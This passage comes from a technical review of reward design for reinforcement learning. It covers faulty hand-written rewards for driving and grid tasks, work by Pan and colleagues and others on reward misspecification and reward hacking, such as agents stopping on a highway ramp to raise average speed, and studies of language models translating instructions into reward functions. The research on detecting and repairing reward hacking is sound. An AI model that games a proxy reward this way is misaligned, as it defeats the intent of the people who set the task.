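These rewards rank individual states sensibly, but the agent maximizes their sum over 200 steps, so it also matters how long it can stay in each state and what it has to go through to reach a better one. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid. An agent that keeps drinking at the water is hungry but hardly ever thirsty, and earns about 0.3 per step. An agent that does the task properly eats for about ten steps at 1.0 before thirst returns, walks nine steps to the water at −1.0, and walks nine steps back at 0.3. That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way back, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

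About nine participants noticed that rewards accumulate. One of them remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, since the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. But the same participant submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. Muslimani and colleagues later used a version of this game to test whether a score measuring how well a reward agrees with someone's preferences helps practitioners choose a reward.

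Drinking is a means to eating, but the faulty reward function treated it as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. An environment is vulnerable if the agent can visit truly rewarding states only occasionally but can visit useful intermediate states without restriction. Potential-based shaping would have avoided the problem here because it rewards the change from thirsty to not thirsty and gives almost no reward for staying that way.

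### The price of a crash

In the driving example from the beginning, with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, the crash had to cost more than 90 before parking ranked above a driver who crashes on one trip in ten. The example appears in lecture slides by Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. More generally, if a crash costs C and a fraction q of trips end in one, the average return is 10 × (1 − q) − C × q, and parking ranks higher only when

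C > 10 × (1 − q) / q

For parking to beat driving when a driver crashes once in 10,000 trips, the crash penalty C would have to exceed 99,990. With a penalty of 50, driving beats parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. The three numbers set this tolerance for crashes even if the designer never calculates it.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, since only one of the ten papers fully described its task. Nine of the rewards could be used to compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher score. For example, if a reward gives 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that takes four good steps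 and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

The other two rewards scored the crash below parking but tolerated a high risk of collision. One gave 1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty for each step. Without the step penalty, ten safe crossings would offset one collision. Knox and colleagues converted these tolerances into kilometres per collision and compared them with figures for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

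One objection is that these penalties were kept low so that agents could learn. If the penalty for crashing is too large, an agent that can't yet drive will learn not to move, and so never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept this but suggest setting the true penalty at the start, training with a smaller one, and raising the smaller one as the agent improves. Their comparison has two limitations. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, Knox's slides show that a reward 46 seconds away counts for only 1% of its stated value. Still, discounting is a poor defence of these rewards, because it would mean that the agents gave little weight to later consequences.

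Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, for example to keep the car in the middle of its lane or discourage it from changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They examined eight of the shaped rewards in detail and found that none of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error.

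The papers in this survey are several years old, but the practice has not changed much. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards added their terms without any priorities, and that engineers had no clear guidelines for tuning weights by hand. The only method they found for checking a reward was eight manual checks proposed by Knox and colleagues, which they considered impractical for complex tasks. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes sparse or badly shaped rewards as a pervasive problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, trains two baseline agents with fixed, hand-set coefficients. Both agents have a coefficient of 2.0 for reaching the goal, but the coefficient for a collision is 0.5 in one and 3.0 in the other.

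*CaRL* (2025) instead drops most of the summed reward terms and mainly rewards completing the route. An infraction either ends the run or reduces the reward by a multiplier. In the CARLA driving simulator, CaRL did much better than other reinforcement learning methods with more complicated rewards.

### Wrong weights and wrong features

Knox and colleagues examined what behavior the rewards encouraged, mostly without training agents on them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks (managing traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game) and trained agents on them. For each task they also defined a "true" reward, which the agents never received. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, and recorded both the proxy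 and true rewards.

In one traffic task, a learned policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change was sudden, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues found a sudden change like this in four of the nine cases.

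They sort the proxies by the type of mistake:

| Mistake in the proxy | Cases | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right features, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different feature for the same idea | 4 | 3 |
| Right feature, measured in only some places | 1 | 1 |

Wrong features did more damage than wrong weights here, which may slightly reassure people who let a language model set only the weights. But the researchers chose how wrong to make each proxy, so the counts don't show how often such mistakes cause harm in practice. Longer training also lowered the true reward in the Atari game, which the table counts as harmless.

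In the diabetes case, the true reward is itself open to dispute. The proxy rewarded low health risk, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward by the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. A patient with good insurance might consider the proxy the correct objective.

In most of the nine cases, the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so a check against ordinary data would not have exposed the fault. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations some ordinary policy encounters, and hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than that policy. Among normal drivers, faster traffic means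 shorter journeys, and none of them park on the ramp to speed up everyone else. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize an agent for reaching situations that the ordinary policy rarely reaches. This improved the true reward in all their test environments, several of which came from Pan and colleagues.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the engineer's reward and add a correction learned from comparisons between the trained agent's behavior and that of a safe reference policy. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On Pan and colleagues' tasks, this method worked at least as well as every alternative tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though the comparisons came from a formula with access to the true reward rather than from a person. These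 results suggest that a hand-written reward can be badly wrong and still be a useful starting point.

Hand-written rewards for newer tasks have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The researchers wrote simple scripts that scored well on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. Rewards written by language models often outscore human ones, but they also have faults.

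### Building a reward from questions

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step procedure that would let non-experts build a reward without trial and error. None of the steps involves training an agent, so the reward can't overfit to an algorithm.

In the first step, people list everything they want and keep asking why each item matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways of saving time, so "minimize time" replaces them. People then choose a measure for each remaining objective, such as trip duration in seconds. This can be difficult. For "minimize collisions", Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, but emergency braking that prevents a crash also produces high values of these measures.

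The second step removes redundant measurements. People draw a graph of which measurements cause which others, and assign each a cost. The reward covers a measurement if it includes it directly or covers all of its immediate causes, and a standard algorithm finds the lowest-cost set that covers everything important. This can conflict with Knox's own advice to reward outcomes. If hard braking and sharp turns cause discomfort, the lowest-cost reward might penalize braking and turning and leave discomfort out. The agent would then be penalized even for hard stops that its passengers welcomed.

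The third step sets the weights. The reward is a weighted sum, and a person answers a series of questions about which of two outcomes is better. If xₐ and x_b list the measurements for the two outcomes and w is the weight vector, preferring the first outcome means that

w · (xₐ − x_b) ≥ 0

Each answer therefore rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a line, or of a plane when there are more weights.

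The driving example makes a good question. Let w₁ be the weight on safe trips and w₂ the weight on avoiding crashes, so that a record of nine safe trips and one crash scores 9w₁ − w₂. Staying parked scores 0. Somebody who would rather stay parked has said that w₂ is at least 9w₁. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights changes no ranking. If a safe trip is worth 10, a crash must cost at least 90, and this single answer has eliminated the original penalty of 50. More answers narrow the range further, as in this invented series:

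| Question: stay parked, or accept this record? | Answer | Possible cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 9 safe trips and 1 crash | Stay parked | At least 90 |
| 9,999 safe trips and 1 crash | Accept | 90 to 99,990 |
| 999 safe trips and 1 crash | Stay parked | 9,990 to 99,990 |

The actual procedure finds a central point in the region of weights that are still possible, then makes up two outcomes whose comparison cuts the region roughly in half at that point. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the acceptable error. Because this growth is logarithmic in κ, greater precision takes few extra questions. With two weights, about 20 halvings are enough to reach ratios of around a million to one. But people may not be able to answer the later questions, since probably few of us have a stable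 opinion on whether one crash in a million trips is acceptable but one in 500,000 is not.

Shi and Knox guarantee that the answers will never conflict, even if the person misreads a question, because every question divides the weights that are still possible and either answer leaves some of them. A wrong answer therefore permanently removes the right weights, and no later answer can reveal the mistake. Methods that treat each answer as only probably correct, such as that of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, need more questions but can recover from a wrong answer.

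The procedure also assumes that a weighted sum can express what the person wants, that every objective has a measurable stand-in, and that people can work out which measurements cause which. The last is a lot to ask of the non-experts the procedure is meant for. Shi and Knox support the procedure with proofs and small illustrations, but they have not yet tried it with people or trained an agent on a reward it produced.

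## How faithfully language models turn instructions into rewards

In Shi and Knox's procedure, people report directly which outcomes they prefer, whereas a language model usually gets a few sentences and has to infer the rest of the person's preferences. Fidelity is how closely the resulting reward's ranking of behaviours matches the ranking that the person who gave the instruction would make.

Suppose someone tells the Simple Spread team to cover the landmarks and try not to collide. They watch the direct run, the cautious run and an idle run in which no agent moves and the distance stays at 1.2, and they like the cautious run best and the idle run least. The table compares three weight vectors, each listing the distance weight and then the collision weight, with γ = 0.9.

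| Weights | Direct | Cautious | Idle | Pairs ranked as the person would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | −10.5 | −12.1 | −16.3 | 2 of 3 |
| (2, 5) | −8.0 | −4.8 | −6.5 | 2 of 3 |
| (3, 3) | −7.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 | 3 of 3 |

Booth and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The first two vectors both score 0.33 but make different mistakes. The vector (5, 2) ranks the wrong run first, while (2, 5) ranks the right run first but places standing still above covering the landmarks with one collision.

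All three vectors run without errors, so working code is no evidence of fidelity. An agent's success isn't good evidence either. An agent can complete a task under an unfaithful reward if the reward's faults don't matter for that task, and it can fail under a faithful one, such as the sparse rule for Simple Spread. Success rates therefore depend on how easy a reward is to learn from as well as on its fidelity.

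### How much a detailed description helps

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, measured fidelity directly on three of Pan and colleagues' simulated tasks: setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and controlling cars on a highway. Each task came with two reward functions, which served as different "true" objectives. Gemini 3 wrote a reward function in Python from a short task description and a list of the simulator's variables.

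In some tests the model got nothing else, and in others it also got either an everyday description of the objective, such as a careful person might write, or a very detailed one. Another language model wrote the detailed description after reading the code of the true reward, so it probably contained more than any real user could supply. The researchers ranked 500 trajectories with the reward the model wrote and with the true one, then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The table gives averages over three repeats for five of the six objectives. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS).

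| True objective | Model writes reward, everyday description | Model writes reward, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
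| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

For the health-risk objective, the model scored 0.16 with no description, and even the detailed description hardly helped. Descriptions did help with treatment cost and with average speed, where the score rose from 0.67 to 1.00. The everyday description did slightly better than the detailed one on three of the five objectives, although with three repeats these small differences may be chance.

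EARS uses a language model to design features and answer questions, but sets the weights with a separate calculation. First, one instance of Gemini 3 plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list objectives, drop those that the simulator's variables can't measure, and write the rest as Python features. They also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could reach in a run.

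A program then generates pairs of outcomes by drawing totals at random from those ranges. One question might compare a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under lighter rules. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare. Gemini 3 answers each question three times based on the description, and the majority answer is used. As in Shi and Knox's procedure, each answer limits the possible weight vectors.

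To choose the next question, the program compares the feature totals of two outcomes, Φ₁ and Φ₂, and finds the highest and lowest values of w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) that the remaining weight vectors w allow. If one value is positive and the other negative, the answer will rule out some weights. Among such pairs, the program presents the one with the widest gap between the two values. A version for answers that may contain mistakes sets the chance of preferring the first outcome at 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂))), so mistakes are most likely when the two outcomes are nearly equal in value. No agent has to act in the environment, which is useful where trial runs are slow or dangerous.

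The comparison also suggests where the errors come from. For health risk, both methods started from the same text, but EARS scored 0.84 and the model's own reward scored 0.21. The text must therefore have contained most of the necessary information, which the model lost when writing the formula. For speed, gaps and comfort, both methods scored about 0.2, so the problem may have been in the text itself.

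The sixth objective shows that a description can look exhaustive and still omit a crucial number. This objective is the first pandemic objective plus a penalty for tightening the rules when infections are very low. Direct prompting failed here even with the detailed description, and EARS reached only 0.32. In the true reward, tightening the rules by one stage when nobody is infected subtracts 10 points, as much as 100 steps of full lockdown in a run of 192 steps. The penalty shrinks as infections rise and reaches zero when 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead. The detailed description gives the penalty's weight but says only that it applies when the infection rate is "negligible or very low". If a model took this to mean below 1% and guessed everything else correctly, its reward would subtract 3.6 points at a rate of 0.4%, where the true reward subtracts 0.4.

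When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues labelled the pairs using the true reward instead of the description, EARS scored 0.73 on this objective, which suggests that the problem lay in the description rather than the features. The comparison is generous, however. The true reward can't score imaginary outcomes, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the final test. They also used 2,000 labelled pairs, far more than most people would be willing to label. They have not yet tried the method with people, who might find it hard to compare outcomes that could never happen.

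High scores also need some caution. The 500 trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward, so they probably include few attempts to exploit the written one, and the researchers didn't train agents on the written rewards to see whether they would exploit them. A written reward can also match an instruction perfectly even if the instruction's author would regret it. The perfect score of 1.00 was for average speed, the same reward that led Pan and colleagues' larger networks to leave a car standing on the ramp. The everyday description of this objective even says that a car may wait on the ramp if that prevents a traffic jam.

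### What goes wrong in the code

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes language models make when designing rewards. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote shaping rewards for small grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby squares. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without shaping, it receives a reward only at the end.

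Two faults recurred. The first, which the researchers call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5% of runs. Booth and colleagues found the same fault in reward functions that people wrote for Hungry Thirsty, where rewards that seemed sensible at each step added up to a total that favored the wrong behavior.

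The second fault was misreading the interface. Some functions used the wrong numbers for actions, or used variables that the simulator doesn't document. A wrong action number may cause no error message, so the code runs and rewards the wrong move. When the prompt listed every action and variable, all the functions tested passed automatic checks for such errors. This fault therefore seems to come more from incomplete documentation than from the model's limits. A third, rarer fault was setting bonuses too small to have any effect.

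Wang and colleagues' remedy is to debug each new reward function. An agent trains on it for 500 runs, and fixed rules check the results. One rule warns of possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The language model then receives its own code, the results and the warning, and rewrites the function. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the final version. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard deviations, over ten repeats, each with its own reward function.

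| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After diagnosis | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |

On DoorKey, the model's first reward functions raised average performance from 2.3% to 58.3%, and diagnosis raised it to 97.6%. The standard deviation around the 58.3% average was 47 points, which is only possible if most of the functions worked almost perfectly or hardly at all. On LavaGap, agents did worse with the model's rewards than with no shaping, even after diagnosis.

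It is also unclear how much the diagnosis itself contributed. Given only the results and a request for something better, the model reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With a standing list of common mistakes but no specific warnings, it reached 87.6% and 70.7%. Most of the benefit may come from telling the model in advance what to avoid. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues tested three models on two tasks and provided the same list and full documentation for the first attempt. Revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another control, the model wrote two functions, and the better one was kept and revised twice without any warnings. This did at least as well as diagnosis on both tasks.

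The warnings can also do harm. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero whatever the robot did. The high reward and zero success rate triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and in response the model removed useful parts of the reward. The robot averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for one trained just as long on the simulator's own reward.

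These tasks suit debugging because people agree on what counts as reaching the goal. When an instruction is vague, a low score may mean only that the model's interpretation differed from the researchers'.

### Older mothers again

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested DLM, which Verma and colleagues used as their comparison, on vaguer instructions in a simulation of ARMMAN's phone calls to mothers. DLM used an early version of Gemini Pro, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

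Behari and colleagues wrote 16 instructions and, for each, a "true" reward that the language model never saw. They compared the features in the true reward with those in the model's reward, measuring precision (the share of the model's features that belong in the true reward) and recall (the share of the true features that the model included). They describe the model as accurate at picking out features, and their figures partly support this. Its rewards often contained the right features, but on 8 of the 16 instructions, average precision on the first attempt was below 0.5. After the model saw how engagement would be divided among groups and revised its reward, recall improved significantly on 13 instructions, but precision stayed below 0.5 on six.

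Even when a model picks the right feature, it must also choose how much weight to give it. For an instruction that favoured older mothers, the true reward gave 0.1 for any engaged mother and 2 more if she was in the oldest group, so an engaged mother in that group was worth 21 times as much as any other engaged mother. The model found the right feature immediately, but its first reward made her worth only 1.7 times as much, and its revised reward 1.2 times. Behari and colleagues offer this as an example of revision refining the weights, but the revision moved the ratio further from their own target. However, the researchers chose the ratio of 21 themselves, and a health worker who wanted to give older mothers some preference might well find 1.2 closer to what they meant.

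The model did worse on the instruction about "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant women who rely on a husband's or relative's phone. In one example, the model's first reward favoured women who used their husband's phone, could not read, or took calls in the evening. The revised version required a husband's phone and enrolment through one of several organizations. Average precision was 0.04 before revision and 0.06 after. Illiteracy is a plausible guess at what the phrase means, and the model can't infer which group the speaker meant from figures on how engagement is divided among groups.

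Even so, the resulting call plans scored well. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a plan trained on the true reward scores 1, the default plan averaged 0.57, the model's first rewards 0.87 and its revised rewards 0.93. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes found substitute features correlated with the right ones. A mother selected because of a substitute feature still counts toward the score if she belongs to the right group. The same reward might do much worse in another district where those features are less correlated.

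### Who judges a revision

Most of these systems let the model see some results and try again. This can correct a mistranslated instruction only if the results are judged against what the person wanted.

| System | What the model revises | Who or what judges the results | What a person can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso and colleagues | Four weights on fixed features | The same model, from summary statistics | Weights and statistics |
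| Wang and colleagues | Reward code | Fixed rules, whose warnings the model reads | Code, success rates and warnings |
| Behari and colleagues | Reward code | The same model, from each group's share of engagement | Code and group shares |
| Ma and colleagues | Reward code with weights | A model that watches video, then a person | Code and the best agent's driving |
| *VORTEX* | A bonus on top of a fixed base reward | A model that compares successive runs | Task score, coverage and written comments |

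In Afonso and colleagues' racing game, the first revision of the reward weights raised the share of completed laps from 12.4% to 73.6%, and the next lowered it to 62.0%. Engineers had explained in the prompt what each weight did and when to raise or lower it, and had told the model to set any weight to zero if it was irrelevant to the stated goal. They had thus done part of the translation from goal to weights before the model started. They also told the model to return the new weights without any explanation, so a designer could see that a weight had changed but not why.

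The published weights show where the human expert went wrong in the final round. In the last four revisions, the expert changed only the penalty for leaving the track, from 1 to 10, 20, 50 and then 100. The last increase coincided with the drop from 93.6% to 26.0%, and more than half the test runs timed out. The five repeats at that setting had a standard deviation of 43 points, so luck may have played a part. The sample prompt in the appendix mistakenly repeats the results for a penalty of 10 under the penalty of 20, so anyone who judged the revisions from that prompt alone would conclude that doubling the penalty had made no difference. The results table shows a rise from 66.0% to 86.8% between those two rounds.

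Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced summary statistics with a model that judged video of the cars. The instruction was deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler parts, and a filter chose five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of trained agents, using video and driving data. One of the researchers commented on the winner, and the comments went into the next prompt.

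GPT-4.1 agreed with people familiar with the game on 74% of comparisons, almost as often as those people agreed with each other (79%). When it had only video, as the people did, agreement fell to 63%. The filter, which kept the rewards that agreed best with earlier comparisons, probably helped little. The researchers found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict results clearly better than chance, but the experiment produced only ten per round.

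The researcher's comments made a large difference. Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times and counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed racing agent. All ten final agents were valid with human comments, but only three were when a language model wrote the comments. A simpler version, with human comments but only one reward per round, produced eight valid agents. A few sentences from a person after each round therefore increased the number of valid agents more than searching over many candidate rewards did. Three of the ten agents from the full procedure with human comments also finished higher than GT Sophy on average, compared with one in each of the other versions.

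However, the person who commented was one of the researchers. A less experienced player might notice less, or might have other ideas about sportsmanship, which contact time and time off the track measure only roughly. Ma and colleagues also point out that users often discover what they want only when they see an agent do something else. In that case the instruction changes along with the reward, so the reward should no longer be judged by how closely it follows the original wording.

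In *VORTEX*, the base reward stays fixed and the language model revises a bonus for particular groups by comparing one run with the next. In the paper's example, the task score falls from 82.4 to 80.7 and coverage of the intended group rises from 22.0% to 27.5%. The model's written feedback recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for those over 60.

The mathematics behind this treats task performance U and departure from the stated preference C as two objectives, and looks for a policy π that maximizes

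λU(π) − (1 − λ)C(π)

for some λ between 0 and 1. When λ is close to 1, performance counts for nearly everything. The paper presents it as an advantage that users never have to set λ. But every bonus the model proposes implies some value of λ. In the example, somebody has to decide whether 5.5 points of coverage are worth 1.7 points of the task score, and without a human judge the language model decides. People can at least see both figures and object, which would be much harder if the model had replaced the whole reward.

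### The same instruction twice

An instruction may not be enough to determine how a reward ranks behaviour, even when the same model writes the reward each time. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for DoorKey, using the same five random seeds for each function. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%), and the seed for almost none. On KeyCorridor, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 50%, but the range was too wide to conclude much.

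The Gran Turismo rewards suggest that the weights may vary more than the features. When Ma and colleagues adjusted only the weights of the rewards GPT-4o had written across their runs to match one of the best, nearly all of them gave almost the same scores as that reward. The researchers had made no special effort to tune the weights, and they suggest that better tuning might make good agents more consistent.

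The choice of model matters too. Wang and colleagues gave three models the same full prompt, and agents trained on each model's first attempts with these success rates, in percent:

| Model | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 ± 41.8 | 52.1 ± 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 ± 28.1 | 84.2 ± 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 62.7 ± 39.9 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on one task and Claude Opus 5 on the other. Ten repeats with such large spreads are too few to show which model is better, but the results in the table suggest that a reward that works with one model's translation may fail with another's. Small changes to what the model is told may also matter. When the researchers removed the written descriptions of events from the interface, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five repeats. They suspect that the descriptions had led the model to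 write overly specific rules.

These results measure how well agents did, but two very different rewards can lead to the same success rate. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) compares reward code directly. It scores parts of the code by their similarity in wording and apparent meaning, and treats parts with no close match as uncertain. This helps find duplicates, but similar code may not produce similar behaviour. For example, "5 × distance + 2 × collisions" and "2 × distance + 5 × collisions" look almost identical, but they rank the direct and cautious runs in opposite orders.

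This evidence does not show whether "avoid collisions" and "don't bump into each other" lead to the same weights. Wang and colleagues, Afonso and colleagues, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test paraphrases. The everyday and detailed descriptions in the EARS study differed in wording and in how much detail they gave.

A test of how much wording matters could start without training any agents. Researchers could take a system with fixed features, such as the five in Keddouri and colleagues' version of Simple Spread, and collect perhaps 20 instructions. They would write five paraphrases of each and check with people that all five mean the same thing. Three language models would then translate every paraphrase five times, producing 1,500 weight vectors. Using each vector as a weighted-sum reward, the researchers would rank one fixed set of trajectories and calculate Kendall's tau between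 the rankings. If wording hardly matters, rankings from two paraphrases should agree about as well as rankings from the same sentence translated twice, and much better than rankings from two different instructions. Researchers could test the effect of the choice of model in the same way, by comparing rankings from different models given the same sentence.

The set of trajectories should include some from agents trained to exploit earlier rewards, since ordinary behaviour may not reveal the differences. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a model that returned (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) for every instruction would be perfectly consistent. The people who wrote the instructions would therefore have to rank the trajectories too.

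## What a weight vector determines and what it leaves open

Even if a language model returned the same weights every time, nobody could tell from the weights alone what the agents would do. In the worked example from Simple Spread, weights of 2 for distance and 5 for collisions favoured the cautious run. If those distances were in metres and an engineer switched the program to centimetres, the direct run would return −352.5 and the cautious run −484.8, so the same weights would favour the direct run. Cutting the distance weight to 0.02 would restore the old ranking.

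Putting every feature on a common scale helps only partly. The features that Keddouri and colleagues wrote all have fixed bounds, but a bounded feature may still vary little in practice. If collisions are rare and the collision feature differs by only 0.1 between a good run and a bad one, then with a weight of 5 it changes the score by 0.5. A coverage feature that differs by 0.5 changes the score by 1.0 with a weight of only 2, so the smaller weight has twice the effect.

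Overlapping features are harder to spot. Of the five features, collision avoidance overlaps with spacing, because agents that spread out also collide less, and each agent's closeness to a landmark overlaps with the whole team's coverage. If two features always rose and fell by the same amount, only the sum of their weights would matter, and (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2.5, 2.5) would be the same reward. A vector with 2 on collisions and 4 on spacing might therefore discourage collisions more than one with 5 on collisions and 0 on spacing, in which case someone who compared only the collision weights would rank the two in the wrong order.

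Doubling every weight changes no ranking if the weighted sum is the whole reward. If the sum is added to a base reward for the task, doubling the weights makes the features count twice as much relative to that reward. A model that answers an instruction with five 5s instead of five 1s gives the features the same emphasis relative to one another, but makes them count five times as much relative to any base reward.

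### Compromises that no weights can reach

A weighted sum also rules out some behaviours, no matter how carefully someone chooses the weights. Three invented plans for ARMMAN's phone calls to mothers illustrate this. The first raises engagement among low-income women by 1 and does nothing for older women, so it scores (1, 0). The second does the reverse and scores (0, 1). The third raises both by 0.4 and scores (0.4, 0.4).

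With nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂, the third plan scores 0.4 × (w₁ + w₂). One of the first two plans scores the larger of the two weights, which is always at least half their sum. So the third plan loses under every weight vector except (0, 0), where all three tie. A health worker who wanted both groups to get something could never get the third plan by adjusting the weights. The product and minimum rules that Verma and colleagues offered would both choose it, since the other two plans score zero under either rule.

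Tossing a coin between the first two plans gives each group 0.5 on average, which is better for both than the third plan. That is a fair reason to reject the third plan if one cares about averages over many programmes, but a poor one for a single programme, where one group would get everything and the other nothing.

The same example shows that a small change in the weights can affect behaviour more than a large one. Moving from (5, 0.1) to (5, 4.9) changes nothing, because the first plan wins both times. Moving from (5, 4.9) to (4.9, 5) shifts all the extra engagement from one group to the other. Even a better compromise, scoring (0.55, 0.55), would win only if the larger weight were less than about 1.22 times the smaller.

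### Why a potential cannot change the best policy

All of this concerns weights inside the reward that defines the task. Weights inside a fixed potential Φ work differently, because each step pays only γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Call the states in a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step pays

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

and the second step, discounted once, pays

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The third step cancels γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and so on down the run. After N steps, only the two ends of this telescoping sum remain:

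γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, the potential is bounded, and γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

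Muslimani and colleagues add that, in runs that never end, shaping preserves the ranking of all possible behaviours if and only if the behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. So when a fidelity test ranks a fixed set of trajectories that start in different states, as they do in Simple Spread, harmless shaping can reorder them and look like a mistranslation.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* showed that other kinds of added reward carry no such guarantee. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proved that potential-based terms are still the only safe additions even when the guarantee has to cover a much smaller set of environments. In a well-known example of an unsafe addition, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to circle near the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50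 metres.

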